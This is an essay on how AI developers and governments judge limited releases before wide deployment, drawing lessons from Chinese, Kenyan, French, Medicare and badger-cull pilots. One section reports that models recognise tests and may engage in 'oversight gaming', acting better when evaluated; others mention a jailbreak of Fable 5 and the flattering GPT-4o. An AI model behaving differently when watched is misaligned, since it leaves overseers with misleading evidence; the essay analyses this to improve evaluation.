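In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund traced how the policy's exception for competitors changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From version 2.0 it might do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0 it starts from weaker promises and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at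 first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, partly because the new reports reveal more about its reasoning. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research three times this year. Version 3.0 described it as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in the abilities of AI systems, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". Each change has a sensible explanation, but Anthropic made each one while measuring its own progress towards the threshold,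 and the last two made the threshold harder to reach on at least one natural reading of the earlier wording.

### Telling an amendment from a moved threshold

Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. Five features of a change help to show whether it is being made for bad reasons, and they follow from the premises of the original argument.

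The timing of a change matters most, because people who have seen the results know which change would help them. They can pick a criterion that the model passed by luck, as a sponsor can after measuring many outcomes. But people can sometimes predict the effect of a change without seeing the results. The reviewers at Peterborough did not use the second cohort's reconviction data, but they knew the men they were reclassifying tended to reoffend often. During an AI release, results arrive from the first day, so the developer has to finish any optional amendments before access begins.

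The developer should also state a reason that would have justified the same change whatever the results, such as contaminated test material rather than disappointment with a score. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their safety framework. However, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) now keep separate documents for their legal duties, so a company may be able to loosen its voluntary policy without having to publish a justification.

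Someone without a stake in the release should approve any change to the criteria. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is stricter than the process for Universal Credit, where officials revised their own list as they went. But the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and under the policy the trust must be consulted on amendments but cannot veto them.

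Loosening a criterion needs more justification than tightening it, because the sponsor usually has an interest in expansion. A reasonable rule is to apply a stricter harm limit at once but delay a looser one until the next release. Replacing a fixed test with a general judgement should count as loosening, even if the company intends to judge severely, because it leaves more room for interpretation. By that standard, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy was looser in one important respect, although it also added a threshold. Companies should vote on such changes separately, because otherwise an unpopular removal may pass along with a popular addition.

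Finally, the developer should report the result under both the old criterion and the new one. This takes little extra work and lets readers see how much the amendment changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a good example. In February the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. When it declared success in October, it kept the original wording and the target date of 1 January 2027 beside the result. Anthropic still judged its own success, but readers can compare its claim with what it had promised.

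Under these rules, a developer can still correct a bad criterion. Suppose OpenAI had decided that the share of misbehaviour its monitors miss could rise by at most five percentage points, and with a new model it rose by seven (both numbers are invented). OpenAI might conclude that the limit of five was needlessly strict and, with independent approval, raise it to eight for later models, but it would still have to report that this model had failed the original criterion.

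## When the limited rollout differs from wide deployment

A developer can write a good criterion, leave it unchanged, meet it honestly and still be wrong about what happens when access widens. The wide release may have different users, and the people running it may put less effort into each user. Some effects arise only once a large share of people have the system. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use. These four causes need separate treatment because a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

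### Richer counties and vetted partners

Since the 1980s, Chinese ministries have tried many policies in selected places before deciding whether to apply them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 of these experiments, and compares the places that took part with those that did not. In 80.7% of the experiments, the trial sites had a higher average GDP per person beforehand than the other places. The government's planning commission had called for "fairly representative" sites in its guidance.

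Officials' careers explain part of the gap. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, and prefectures joined more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. A ministry also gave a province 28.8% more experiments after someone who had worked in that province became minister. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places. The bias was slightly stronger for simple policies than for complicated ones. If ministries had favoured prosperous, well-run places to give difficult policies a fairer test, it should have been strongest for complicated policies.

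A biased choice of trial sites can hide how a policy would perform elsewhere. From 2003, China's government let provinces deal directly with some of their counties, bypassing the prefectures in between, in the hope of faster growth. More than 1,100 counties joined over ten years, starting with richer ones. The richer counties benefited, but the poorer ones did worse than before. Wang and Yang project that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. Anyone who had judged the reform by its first two years would have expected it to succeed. The trial was later extended to poorer counties, and the government never made the reform national.

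The first users of an AI system can be atypical. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI initially released the model only to users whom the White House had specifically approved. Organisations like the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have specialists who mostly ask about their own field and notice wrong answers.

A different mix of questions alone can reverse a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes a serious error on 0.5% of programming questions and 3% of health questions, and that the developer accepts at most 1% overall. If 90% of the partners' questions are about programming and the rest are about health, the overall rate is 0.75% and the model passes. If 60% of the public's questions are about health and the rest are about programming, the rate is 2% and it fails.

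A developer that knows roughly what the public will ask can correct for this by giving the health questions more weight. But it can't do the same for misuse. If none of the partners tried to break into a hospital, the developer has no such cases to reweight. Similarly, the early Universal Credit tests provided no evidence about couples because they included none.

Vetted experts can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in most people's hands. A skilled security team may get attacks out of a model that an ordinary criminal could not. Overestimating the danger at least errs toward caution, as the written biology tests did.

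### Who runs the programme

Local governments at Chinese trial sites also put more effort into the policies being tested, spending about 5% more in the relevant policy area while an experiment was running. The increase was larger where leaders had stronger hopes of promotion. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other places when the policy went national.

Across the policies that became national, the effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than within them. That figure reflects the choice of sites, the extra effort and anything else that differed, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of effort. The central government didn't fully allow for these differences, as Wang and Yang also conclude in their 2025 published version. When a trial county's revenue from land conversion doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points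 more likely to go national.

A trial in Kenya isolates the effect of who runs a programme much better. Small trials, including one that a charity ran in western Kenya, had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the government could get the same result. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools, from all eight provinces, into three groups of 64. One group received money for a contract teacher under the charity World Vision, another under the Ministry of Education, and the control group received none. The charity and the ministry offered teachers identical contracts.

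The teachers started in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in October 2011. Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by only 0.02 in the ministry's. These figures are adjusted because the ministry's schools happened to have higher scores at the start. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Bold and colleagues had good statistical reasons to adjust, and they found no sign of a fault when they checked the random draw and the test data, but the evidence is less clear-cut than it looks from the adjusted figures alone.

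The ministry's teachers were at least as qualified as the charity's, since more of them had post-secondary education. But the ministry paid its teachers an average of three months late, compared with two months at the charity, and pupils learned less where the delays were longer. Monitoring visits were also less common in the ministry's schools.

Politics may have hurt the ministry's program more than administration did. In October 2010, four months after the pilot began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the results. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the pilot teachers, but almost 40% of those under the ministry thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those under the charity. A teacher who expects a permanent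 job whatever happens has less reason to work hard to get a contract renewed. A union is unlikely to strike over 64 teachers, so if this explanation is right, part of the ministry's failure was an effect of scale.

The ministry got better results where it hired the teachers centrally, paid them more and trained school committees to supervise them. Scores there rose by about half a standard deviation, though the figure is very uncertain because only four schools had that combination. Despite these results, the national programme dropped the training.

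In an AI preview, the developer is in the charity's position. OpenAI said that during the GPT-5.6 preview it would be testing and "coordinating closely with partners". This is sensible, but the partners then try the model with help from engineers who answer their questions and fix their set-up. Such help is hard to extend to everyone, as was the service that a dozen case managers gave the first 500 Universal Credit claimants. Customers also try harder during a preview, because they tend to give a new tool to their keenest staff.

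Automated monitoring is easier to expand. When OpenAI's own staff used GPT-6 Astra with tools, OpenAI monitored all of that work for misbehaviour, and the system paged people who could stop a task. The company then built a similar system for outside customers, which it said required significant computing. A company can buy enough computing to check a thousand times as many tasks, but it would also need enough staff to read a thousand times as many alerts. A developer that meets a criterion such as "staff respond to every serious alert within ten minutes" during a preview may therefore fail to meet it after wide deployment, when there are more alerts.

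### Effects that appear only at scale

Some programmes help their users partly by making other people worse off. In France, private agencies gave intensive job counselling to graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The government paid an agency in full only if the client found a job with a contract of at least six months and was still employed six months later. Earlier studies had found good results for this kind of counselling, but most compared counselled jobseekers with others in the same area. If the counselled people took jobs that their neighbours would otherwise have got, that comparison would count each job twice, as a gain for one person and a loss for the other.

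Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, designed a trial that could detect this. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to each of five rates, so that agencies would offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers. They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each market would get the offer. In the 0% markets, the researchers could see how jobseekers fared when none of their competitors had help.

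After eight months, unemployed people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same markets who were not offered it. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in markets with no counselling at all. For every 1,000 people offered counselling, this means 25 more stable jobs compared with others in the same markets, but only about four more compared with markets with no counselling, a difference that could be due to chance. In later surveys, at 12 to 20 months, people offered counselling no longer had an advantage even over others in the same markets.

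The loss to the neighbours was significant only at the 10% level, and it was clear for men but not for women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. It was largest in depressed areas during the recession. This fits the economic theory that searching harder mostly helps a person get a job ahead of someone else when vacancies are few, and is more likely to add to employment when employers can easily create jobs.

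An AI preview can mislead when early users benefit because others don't have the model. If a few applicants use a model to write better job applications, they may win interviews that others would have had. Once everyone uses it, employers may give written applications less weight. A developer that compared early users with non-users would report a benefit that mostly disappears at general availability.

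In cybersecurity, a model's value to its early users depends on who else has it. While only defenders have access, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. After a general release, both sides search for the same flaws, and a hospital that installs updates slowly may be worse off than before, even if every early partner benefited. Attackers will share whatever gets past the safeguards, so the refusal rate measured in the first weeks may fall, though defenders will respond with better detection and it may recover. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Neither side could have adapted much in that time.

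Developers could copy the French design when users fall into separate groups. A developer could offer a model to none, a quarter, half or all of the sales staff at different firms, and see whether colleagues without it lose commission. But even with 235 markets, Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether the neighbours' losses grew with the share of people offered counselling. Eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of the young jobseekers they might compete with, so offering counselling to 75% of graduates instead of 25% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered it by less than ten percentage points. The design hardly works for cyberattacks, because an attacker can reach computers in every group, including those meant for comparison.

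### Models that recognise a test

People behave differently when someone important is watching, as the Chinese officials did with their budgets, and AI models have begun to show signs of doing the same. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. By 2026, such signs were common in GPT-6 Astra and even more common in GPT-6.2 Astra.

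A capable model will notice that many tests are contrived, and noticing is not misconduct. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Only oversight gaming makes a good score misleading. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on test awareness.

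Clean test results provide less evidence about ordinary use if the model can recognise the tests. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 independent tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 3,300. If the model recognises 40% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, those 4,000 runs provide no evidence about ordinary use, and the remaining 6,000 support a bound of only 1 in 2,000. That loss would be tolerable, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the share it recognises could be higher than its transcripts suggest. If it recognised 95% of them, only 500 runs would count, and the bound would be about 1 in 170.

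Relying only on the tests a model didn't recognise assumes that they resemble the ones it did. They may not, because a scenario with a dramatic opportunity for harm probably looks more artificial than a routine office task. The developer would then have good evidence about routine tasks and very little about dangerous ones. More reassuringly, the model may also suspect a test in much of its real work and behave well there for the same reason. A developer shouldn't rely on this, since the suspicion could fade as the model does more work that is obviously real.

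In a limited release the model does real work, which it is less likely to take for a test. OpenAI did this internally, restricting Astra for an initial period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. But outside partners may begin with practice exercises, such as asking a model to find flaws they already know about, and the model might recognise these as tests. So the developer should count exercises and real work separately. If the model misbehaves more often in real work than in tests of similar tasks, the developer has reason to distrust the tests. If the rates are similar, that is reassuring only about common faults.

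### Making the early stage more like the later one

The most direct way to get typical users is to choose them at random from everyone who will have access later. For example, a developer can switch on a new model for a random 1% of existing accounts, and draw extra people from groups that would otherwise be too small to study. Asking for volunteers is not enough. In China, trial sites were less representative when local governments could volunteer than when the central government assigned them.

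Random selection is much better at finding common problems than rare attackers. If one user in 100,000 is a serious attacker (an invented rate), a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any, while a release to 500 million people would include about 5,000. Attackers can also open new accounts once they hear that a model is useful to them, and a sample of existing accounts would miss these. For a model with dangerous abilities, choosing users at random would also defeat the purpose of a restricted release, which is to give defenders a head start. Randomising access makes sense only for a version whose safeguards the developer already has good reason to trust.

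Another remedy is an intermediate stage in which ordinary users get only the low-risk functions. They might ask questions and edit documents, while the model refuses advanced security work and cannot act on their computers. The developer would learn how people without specialist knowledge phrase requests and which wrong answers they believe. It would also get its first real count of the people who ask for the forbidden functions, and see how they try to get them.

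This stage provides little evidence about the functions that are switched off, and a patient attacker may wait until they are switched on. So when the developer later lets the model act on people's computers, it should treat that as a new stage with its own criterion, even if the users stay the same. Developers can also misjudge which functions are low-risk. The flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged rash decisions through conversation alone.

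The developer should restate its criteria before each step, because the same words can mean something different for a new group. In the programming and health example, a limit of 1% on each subject would have revealed the problem during the preview, whatever the mix of questions, provided there were enough health questions to measure the rate. Before general availability, the developer could also require the model to pass during a final two weeks in which partners get only the support that ordinary customers will get. Engineers would stop helping with set-up but keep watching for serious harm, so the trial would still be somewhat easier than general availability.

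Restating a criterion gives the developer a chance to loosen it. To prevent this, the developer can keep the same limit on acceptable harm and change only the population, the level of support and the number of cases. If it also wants to accept more harm, it should say that it is amending the criterion.

A company that releases several models a year can also measure how much its own preview results differ from results after wide release. The 74% from Chinese growth policies should not be applied to AI models, but a developer can compare the rate of serious errors in each preview with the rate three months after general availability. If the rate has usually doubled, a preview result of 0.6% is too high for a limit of 1%. This comparison works only for errors that occur in both stages, so it cannot correct for a kind of misuse that no early user attempted.

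## Who judges the result and what it obliges them to do

After allowing for all these differences, a developer still has to decide whether its own product's corrected result is good enough. Any pilot involves four jobs: setting the criterion, measuring the result, judging whether the result meets the criterion, and deciding what to do about it. For Universal Credit, officials within one programme did almost all of this. At Peterborough, outside assessors measured reconvictions and a contract determined the payment from their figure, but the ministry still ended the pilot early for unrelated reasons.

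Giving an outsider only one of these jobs may achieve little. An independent evaluator cannot stop a minister who is free to ignore the findings, and a binding rule is weak if the sponsor decides what counts as meeting it.

### The Medicare expansion test

The United States has divided these jobs by law for one large group of pilots. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act created an Innovation Center inside the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). This agency runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. The centre pilots new ways of organising care and paying for it. According to CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*, the health secretary may expand a pilot, even to the whole country, if three conditions hold:

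1. The secretary expects expansion either to reduce spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve quality without increasing spending.
2. The chief actuary of CMS certifies that expansion would not increase net spending on the programme.
3. The secretary determines that expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

Congress therefore set the criterion. Outside organisations measure the results, generally against a matched comparison group, as Liz Fowler, then the centre's director, explained in *CMMI Testimony on Evaluating the Shift to Value-Based Care* (2024). The secretary and the chief actuary judge those results. CMS runs the pilots and employs the chief actuary, but it can dismiss the actuary only for cause.

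Once testing has begun, the law requires the centre to change or end a pilot unless it finds that the pilot meets the first condition. If the result is good, the secretary may expand the pilot but doesn't have to. Nobody can challenge the centre in court for ending or changing a pilot.

GAO's audit *CMS Innovation Center* (March 2026) found that the centre had committed $11.4 billion from 2011 to 2024 and tested 70 pilots, four of which CMS had certified for expansion. One required approval before Medicare would pay for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, and saved $1 billion over five years. Another, which rewarded home health agencies for better care, saved $949 million. A third, in which groups of doctors and hospitals took more responsibility for their patients' costs, saved $384 million in two years. The fourth and smallest coached people at risk of diabetes to change their diet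 and habits, and saved $2,650 per person in its first 15 months.

### The cost of patients living longer

The diabetes scheme exposed a gap in the criterion. People who avoid diabetes tend to live longer, and Medicare pays for their care in the extra years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a prevention scheme saves $2,000 per person in treatment and extends life by an average of two months, and that Medicare spends $15,000 a year on each person. The extra two months cost $2,500, so the scheme fails because it raises spending by $500 per person, but it would have passed if it had not extended people's lives.

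On 18 February 2016 Patrick Conway, a senior CMS official who also ran the Innovation Center, sent the chief actuary a two-paragraph memo, *Actuarial Certification of Prevention Models* (Conway, 2016). He wrote that CMS had decided that the costs of longer life were "not appropriate for consideration" in evaluating net spending. The chief actuary certified the diabetes scheme 25 days later.

CMS was right to exclude those costs, because counting them would have made a treatment look better the sooner its patients died. But the money is still spent, and a budget official could reasonably object that "net program spending" ought to include all of it. The choice was a value judgement, like Senator Moynihan's comparison of lost work with broken marriages, and the head of the organisation whose pilot was under review made it after the testing had ended. CMS did put the decision in writing and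 give a reason that applied to every prevention scheme. It could have done both in 2012, before the diabetes pilot began, since nobody needed results to foresee that prevention might prolong lives.

### Whether four out of 70 is too few

The test was less harsh than the figure of four suggests. Of the 70 pilots, 24 were still running in January 2025, so CMS had certified about 9% of those that had finished. Few of the pilots saved money. Besides the four, GAO lists only three that achieved net savings during testing, and officials gave various reasons for not expanding them, including limited participation.

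The Congressional Budget Office originally expected the centre to reduce federal spending. In 2023 it estimated that the centre had instead increased spending by $5.4 billion over its first decade, because the pilots cost $7.9 billion to run and saved only about $2.6 billion. Without a spending test, officials might have expanded many of the pilots anyway.

Some schemes may have failed because of the way the centre tested them. Most were voluntary, so the centre offered generous payments to attract doctors and hospitals, which used up the savings. Those who joined often expected to earn a bonus, and they could leave if they started losing money. In the 18 completed pilots for which GAO examined dropout, between 0% and 78% of the participating organisations left. Compulsory participation, which the centre is now requiring in more of its pilots, would correct some of these problems, but a lower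 threshold would correct none of them. Primary care pilots may also end before better care has had time to save money.

The argument that the test is too strict is stronger for quality. The law allows CMS to expand a scheme that improves care at no extra cost, but CMS has never expanded one mainly for that reason. Its evaluators relied heavily on insurance claims, which record the services a patient received but show little about the patient's experience. A scheme could have noticeably improved patients' lives without anyone measuring the improvement. In 2024 the centre said it would set quality goals earlier and ask patients more often about their results.

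Fowler argued that the centre had learned something useful even from the schemes that failed the test. CMS has put parts of several pilots into its permanent programmes without expanding the whole pilot. This is often sensible, but it lets a component spread without passing the test that applies to the complete scheme. An AI developer could do the same by rejecting a model for general release and then adding its most popular function to an older product.

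### Certification before the pilot

From January 2027 the chief actuary will have a similar role in Medicaid demonstrations, in which states try out changes to the programme, but will judge each one before it is approved. CMS (2026) explained to state officials in June that, under a new law, it may not approve a demonstration unless the chief actuary first certifies that the demonstration is not expected to increase federal Medicaid spending. CMS currently sets a spending limit for each demonstration, and a state that exceeds it has to return the excess federal money. CMS intends to abolish these limits and the final check against them. It would still monitor costs, and a state that overspent would have to show that the next period would not raise spending.

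This protects the budget from ideas that are obviously expensive, but it replaces a measured result with a forecast. Forecasts are least reliable for new ideas, which are the ones most worth piloting. The budget office, for example, expected savings from the Innovation Center and later found a loss. Congress had also barred CMS from requiring the centre's pilots to be budget neutral at the start. If AI regulators required proof of a model's real-world benefits before any limited release, developers would have a similar problem, because they would need the limited release to get the proof.

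### England's badger culls

An independent judge may have no power over what follows. Badgers carry bovine tuberculosis, and in 2013 the British government ran trial culls in Somerset and Gloucestershire to find out whether marksmen could shoot enough of them humanely. The target was to kill at least 70% of the badgers in each area within six weeks, because earlier research suggested that a smaller cull might make the survivors roam and spread the disease. The government appointed an independent panel of experts to judge the results. For the shooting to count as humane, the panel wanted no more than 5% of the badgers to take over five minutes to die.

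The culls missed both targets. The panel reported in 2014 that the marksmen and trappers together had killed fewer than half the badgers in either area, and that between 7.4% and 22.8% of those shot were still alive after five minutes. The environment secretary, Owen Paterson, postponed the culls planned for other areas but continued the two trials with changed methods. The government did not keep the panel for the second year. The Badger Trust, a charity, argued in court that ministers had to keep it, but lost. The cull spread to Dorset in 2015 and to seven more areas in 2016.

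The panel's verdict led ministers to delay the expansion and try to improve the shooting. They could fairly say that a first attempt at an unfamiliar method should not settle its future. But a failed test is a reason to repeat it with the same judge, and nothing obliged ministers to do that.

### Trial results that cities did not use

Officials also ignore results they have no reason to dislike. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. The cities had worked with behavioural scientists to test letters and other messages to residents. They later adopted a tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. The best predictor was whether the city already sent the message before the trial. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing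 messages and 12% of new messages.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos attribute this mainly to inertia. When a letter already goes out every month, someone only has to keep the better wording, but a new letter needs a budget and a person to send it. In an AI company, inertia probably favours expansion because the launch already has a date and a team, so staff can easily overlook a criterion they have to remember to apply. If access stays closed until someone records a pass, inertia delays expansion instead.

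A disappointing result can also make officials less willing to test. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, emailed 734,070 people in Illinois to test whether small payments would persuade them to open college savings accounts. The payments made no real difference. When Briscese and List told state officials who run such accounts, the officials sensibly became less keen to expand the payments, but they also wanted fewer experiments of any kind. Members of the public who heard the result still supported experiments, but they had less trust in the institution that ran this one. Officials who expect their institution to lose trust in this way have a reason to leave the next programme untested, unless a law requires the test.

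### The American government's decisions in 2026

The US government began to influence the release of AI models in June 2026, without a published test like Medicare's. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published, directed officials to design a classified method for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The order provides for a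 capability threshold but doesn't specify what result would permit or prevent a wider release.

Ten days later, a US government export control directive barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not give specific details of the danger. The company believed that officials were reacting to a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to find flaws in a particular piece of software. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

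Anthropic's main objection is persuasive, although the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem and officials may have had evidence they did not share. No company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that a single narrow one justifies a recall would stop nearly all releases. A usable rule would have to state how much more a jailbreak must help an attacker than other models already do.

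*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Nobody had announced 99% as the requirement. The figure covers a single known technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block the next one.

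Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The launch began on 26 June with about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week, and it understood that the government would support a general release unless further testing raised concerns. That was a stopping rule with no description of what would count as a concern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

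Officials disagreed about whether the government had approved these releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. A week later, after a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". By the official's account, OpenAI alone was responsible for the general release, but if the source was right, the government had made the decision and would not take responsibility for it.

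The government published no criteria for withdrawing Fable 5, restoring it or opening GPT-5.6 to everyone. It finished the voluntary framework in August and showed it to selected companies, but did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had seen it.

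Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published set of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. But the government could have stated what kind of result delays a release, how long the delay may last and who decides, without revealing any tests.

### Approval, testing periods and waiting periods

Members of Congress have proposed giving such decisions a legal basis. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the newsletter Transformer compared Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

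Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed compulsory outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Third Way, a think tank, wants compulsory vetting before release. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part.

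| Proposal | Who would judge | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order (in force) | The NSA's director, on whether a model is covered | Up to 30 days' early access for the government, if the developer agrees |
| FRONTIER Act | New federal regulator | Regulator could block a dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New federal regulator | No release of an advanced model without approval |
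| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New federal regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Regulator could block a model or require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's plan | Government, with outside testers | Government could block risky training; 60 to 90 days' wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Third Way | Government reviewers | A model that fails would stay unreleased |
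| Ball's plan | Private certifiers under government oversight | Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |

One advantage of a waiting period is that nobody can dispute whether a developer has met it. But it only sets how long the developer must wait, so a developer that learns something alarming on day 20 could still go ahead on day 61 unless another rule prevents it. Amodei's wait applies to a model's use in AI research, so it would not by itself delay a release to customers. For anything the wait doesn't cover, his plan relies on testing and the power to block.

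A longer testing period helps only by producing more cases. A limited release that handles 20,000 tasks a day, split evenly between the old model and the new one, could detect a doubling in a fault's rate after 30 days if the fault occurred about once in 13,000 tasks with the old model. After 90 days, it could detect a doubling from about once in 38,000 tasks, which is still far more frequent than one in a million. If the government's 30 days come before any outside partner has the model, they produce evidence only from the government's own tests and none from customers.

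Compulsory approval gives a bad result the most force, but it depends on a criterion. A regulator that can block a model without a binding standard would be in much the same position as the Commerce Department in June, though with clearer legal authority. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recommends that Congress allow only temporary restrictions, require the government to disclose them, and let companies challenge them in court. Medicare's law provides no court review when a pilot ends, but an AI company has more at stake because a recall can remove a product from customers who already depend on it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by law.

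The judge also needs enough staff. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for reliable assessments. The Medicare centre committed $789 million in 2024, more than 50 times as much, although that also paid for running its pilots. The executive order gives the leading role in evaluation largely to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies, whereas the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would give it to CAISI. Those agencies know more about attacks, but a civilian unit like CAISI could more easily publish its reasoning. In June, however, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

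### Delay, capture and competition

OpenAI agreed to the GPT-5.6 preview but objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer networks. This harm is real, and it grows if attackers already have something similar. Early access for defenders only reduces it, since a list of 20 companies leaves out most hospitals and water utilities. A deadline for the reviewers would help too, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens when they miss it. If the release may go ahead anyway, an understaffed office will let dangerous models through, but if it must wait, the developer is penalized for the government's slowness. One compromise would let the release proceed at the deadline unless the reviewers name a published criterion that the model has failed or a specific test that they still need to finish.

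Companies might also capture the process and write rules that suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The secret framework is open to the same charge. Axios reported in September that the government had shown a draft to selected companies, which sent back edits. On the day the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Amazon, which had written the report on the Fable 5 jailbreak, would then be helping to set the scale for flaws in Anthropic's models while selling access to them.

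Regulators can't exclude the companies, because the companies know the most about the models. But regulators can publish the drafts and the companies' comments, and give the final judgement to someone whose job doesn't depend on the outcome, as Congress did with the chief actuary. That would also limit favouritism by politicians. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules a president could approve one company's model and hold back that of a competitor in which he had no investment. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

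Smaller American developers fear that secret rules favour the companies invited to see them, and Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned the US government might be deciding which companies get a head start. A threshold based on capability should spare most small companies the cost of a review, but they can know whether they are exempt only if the threshold is published.

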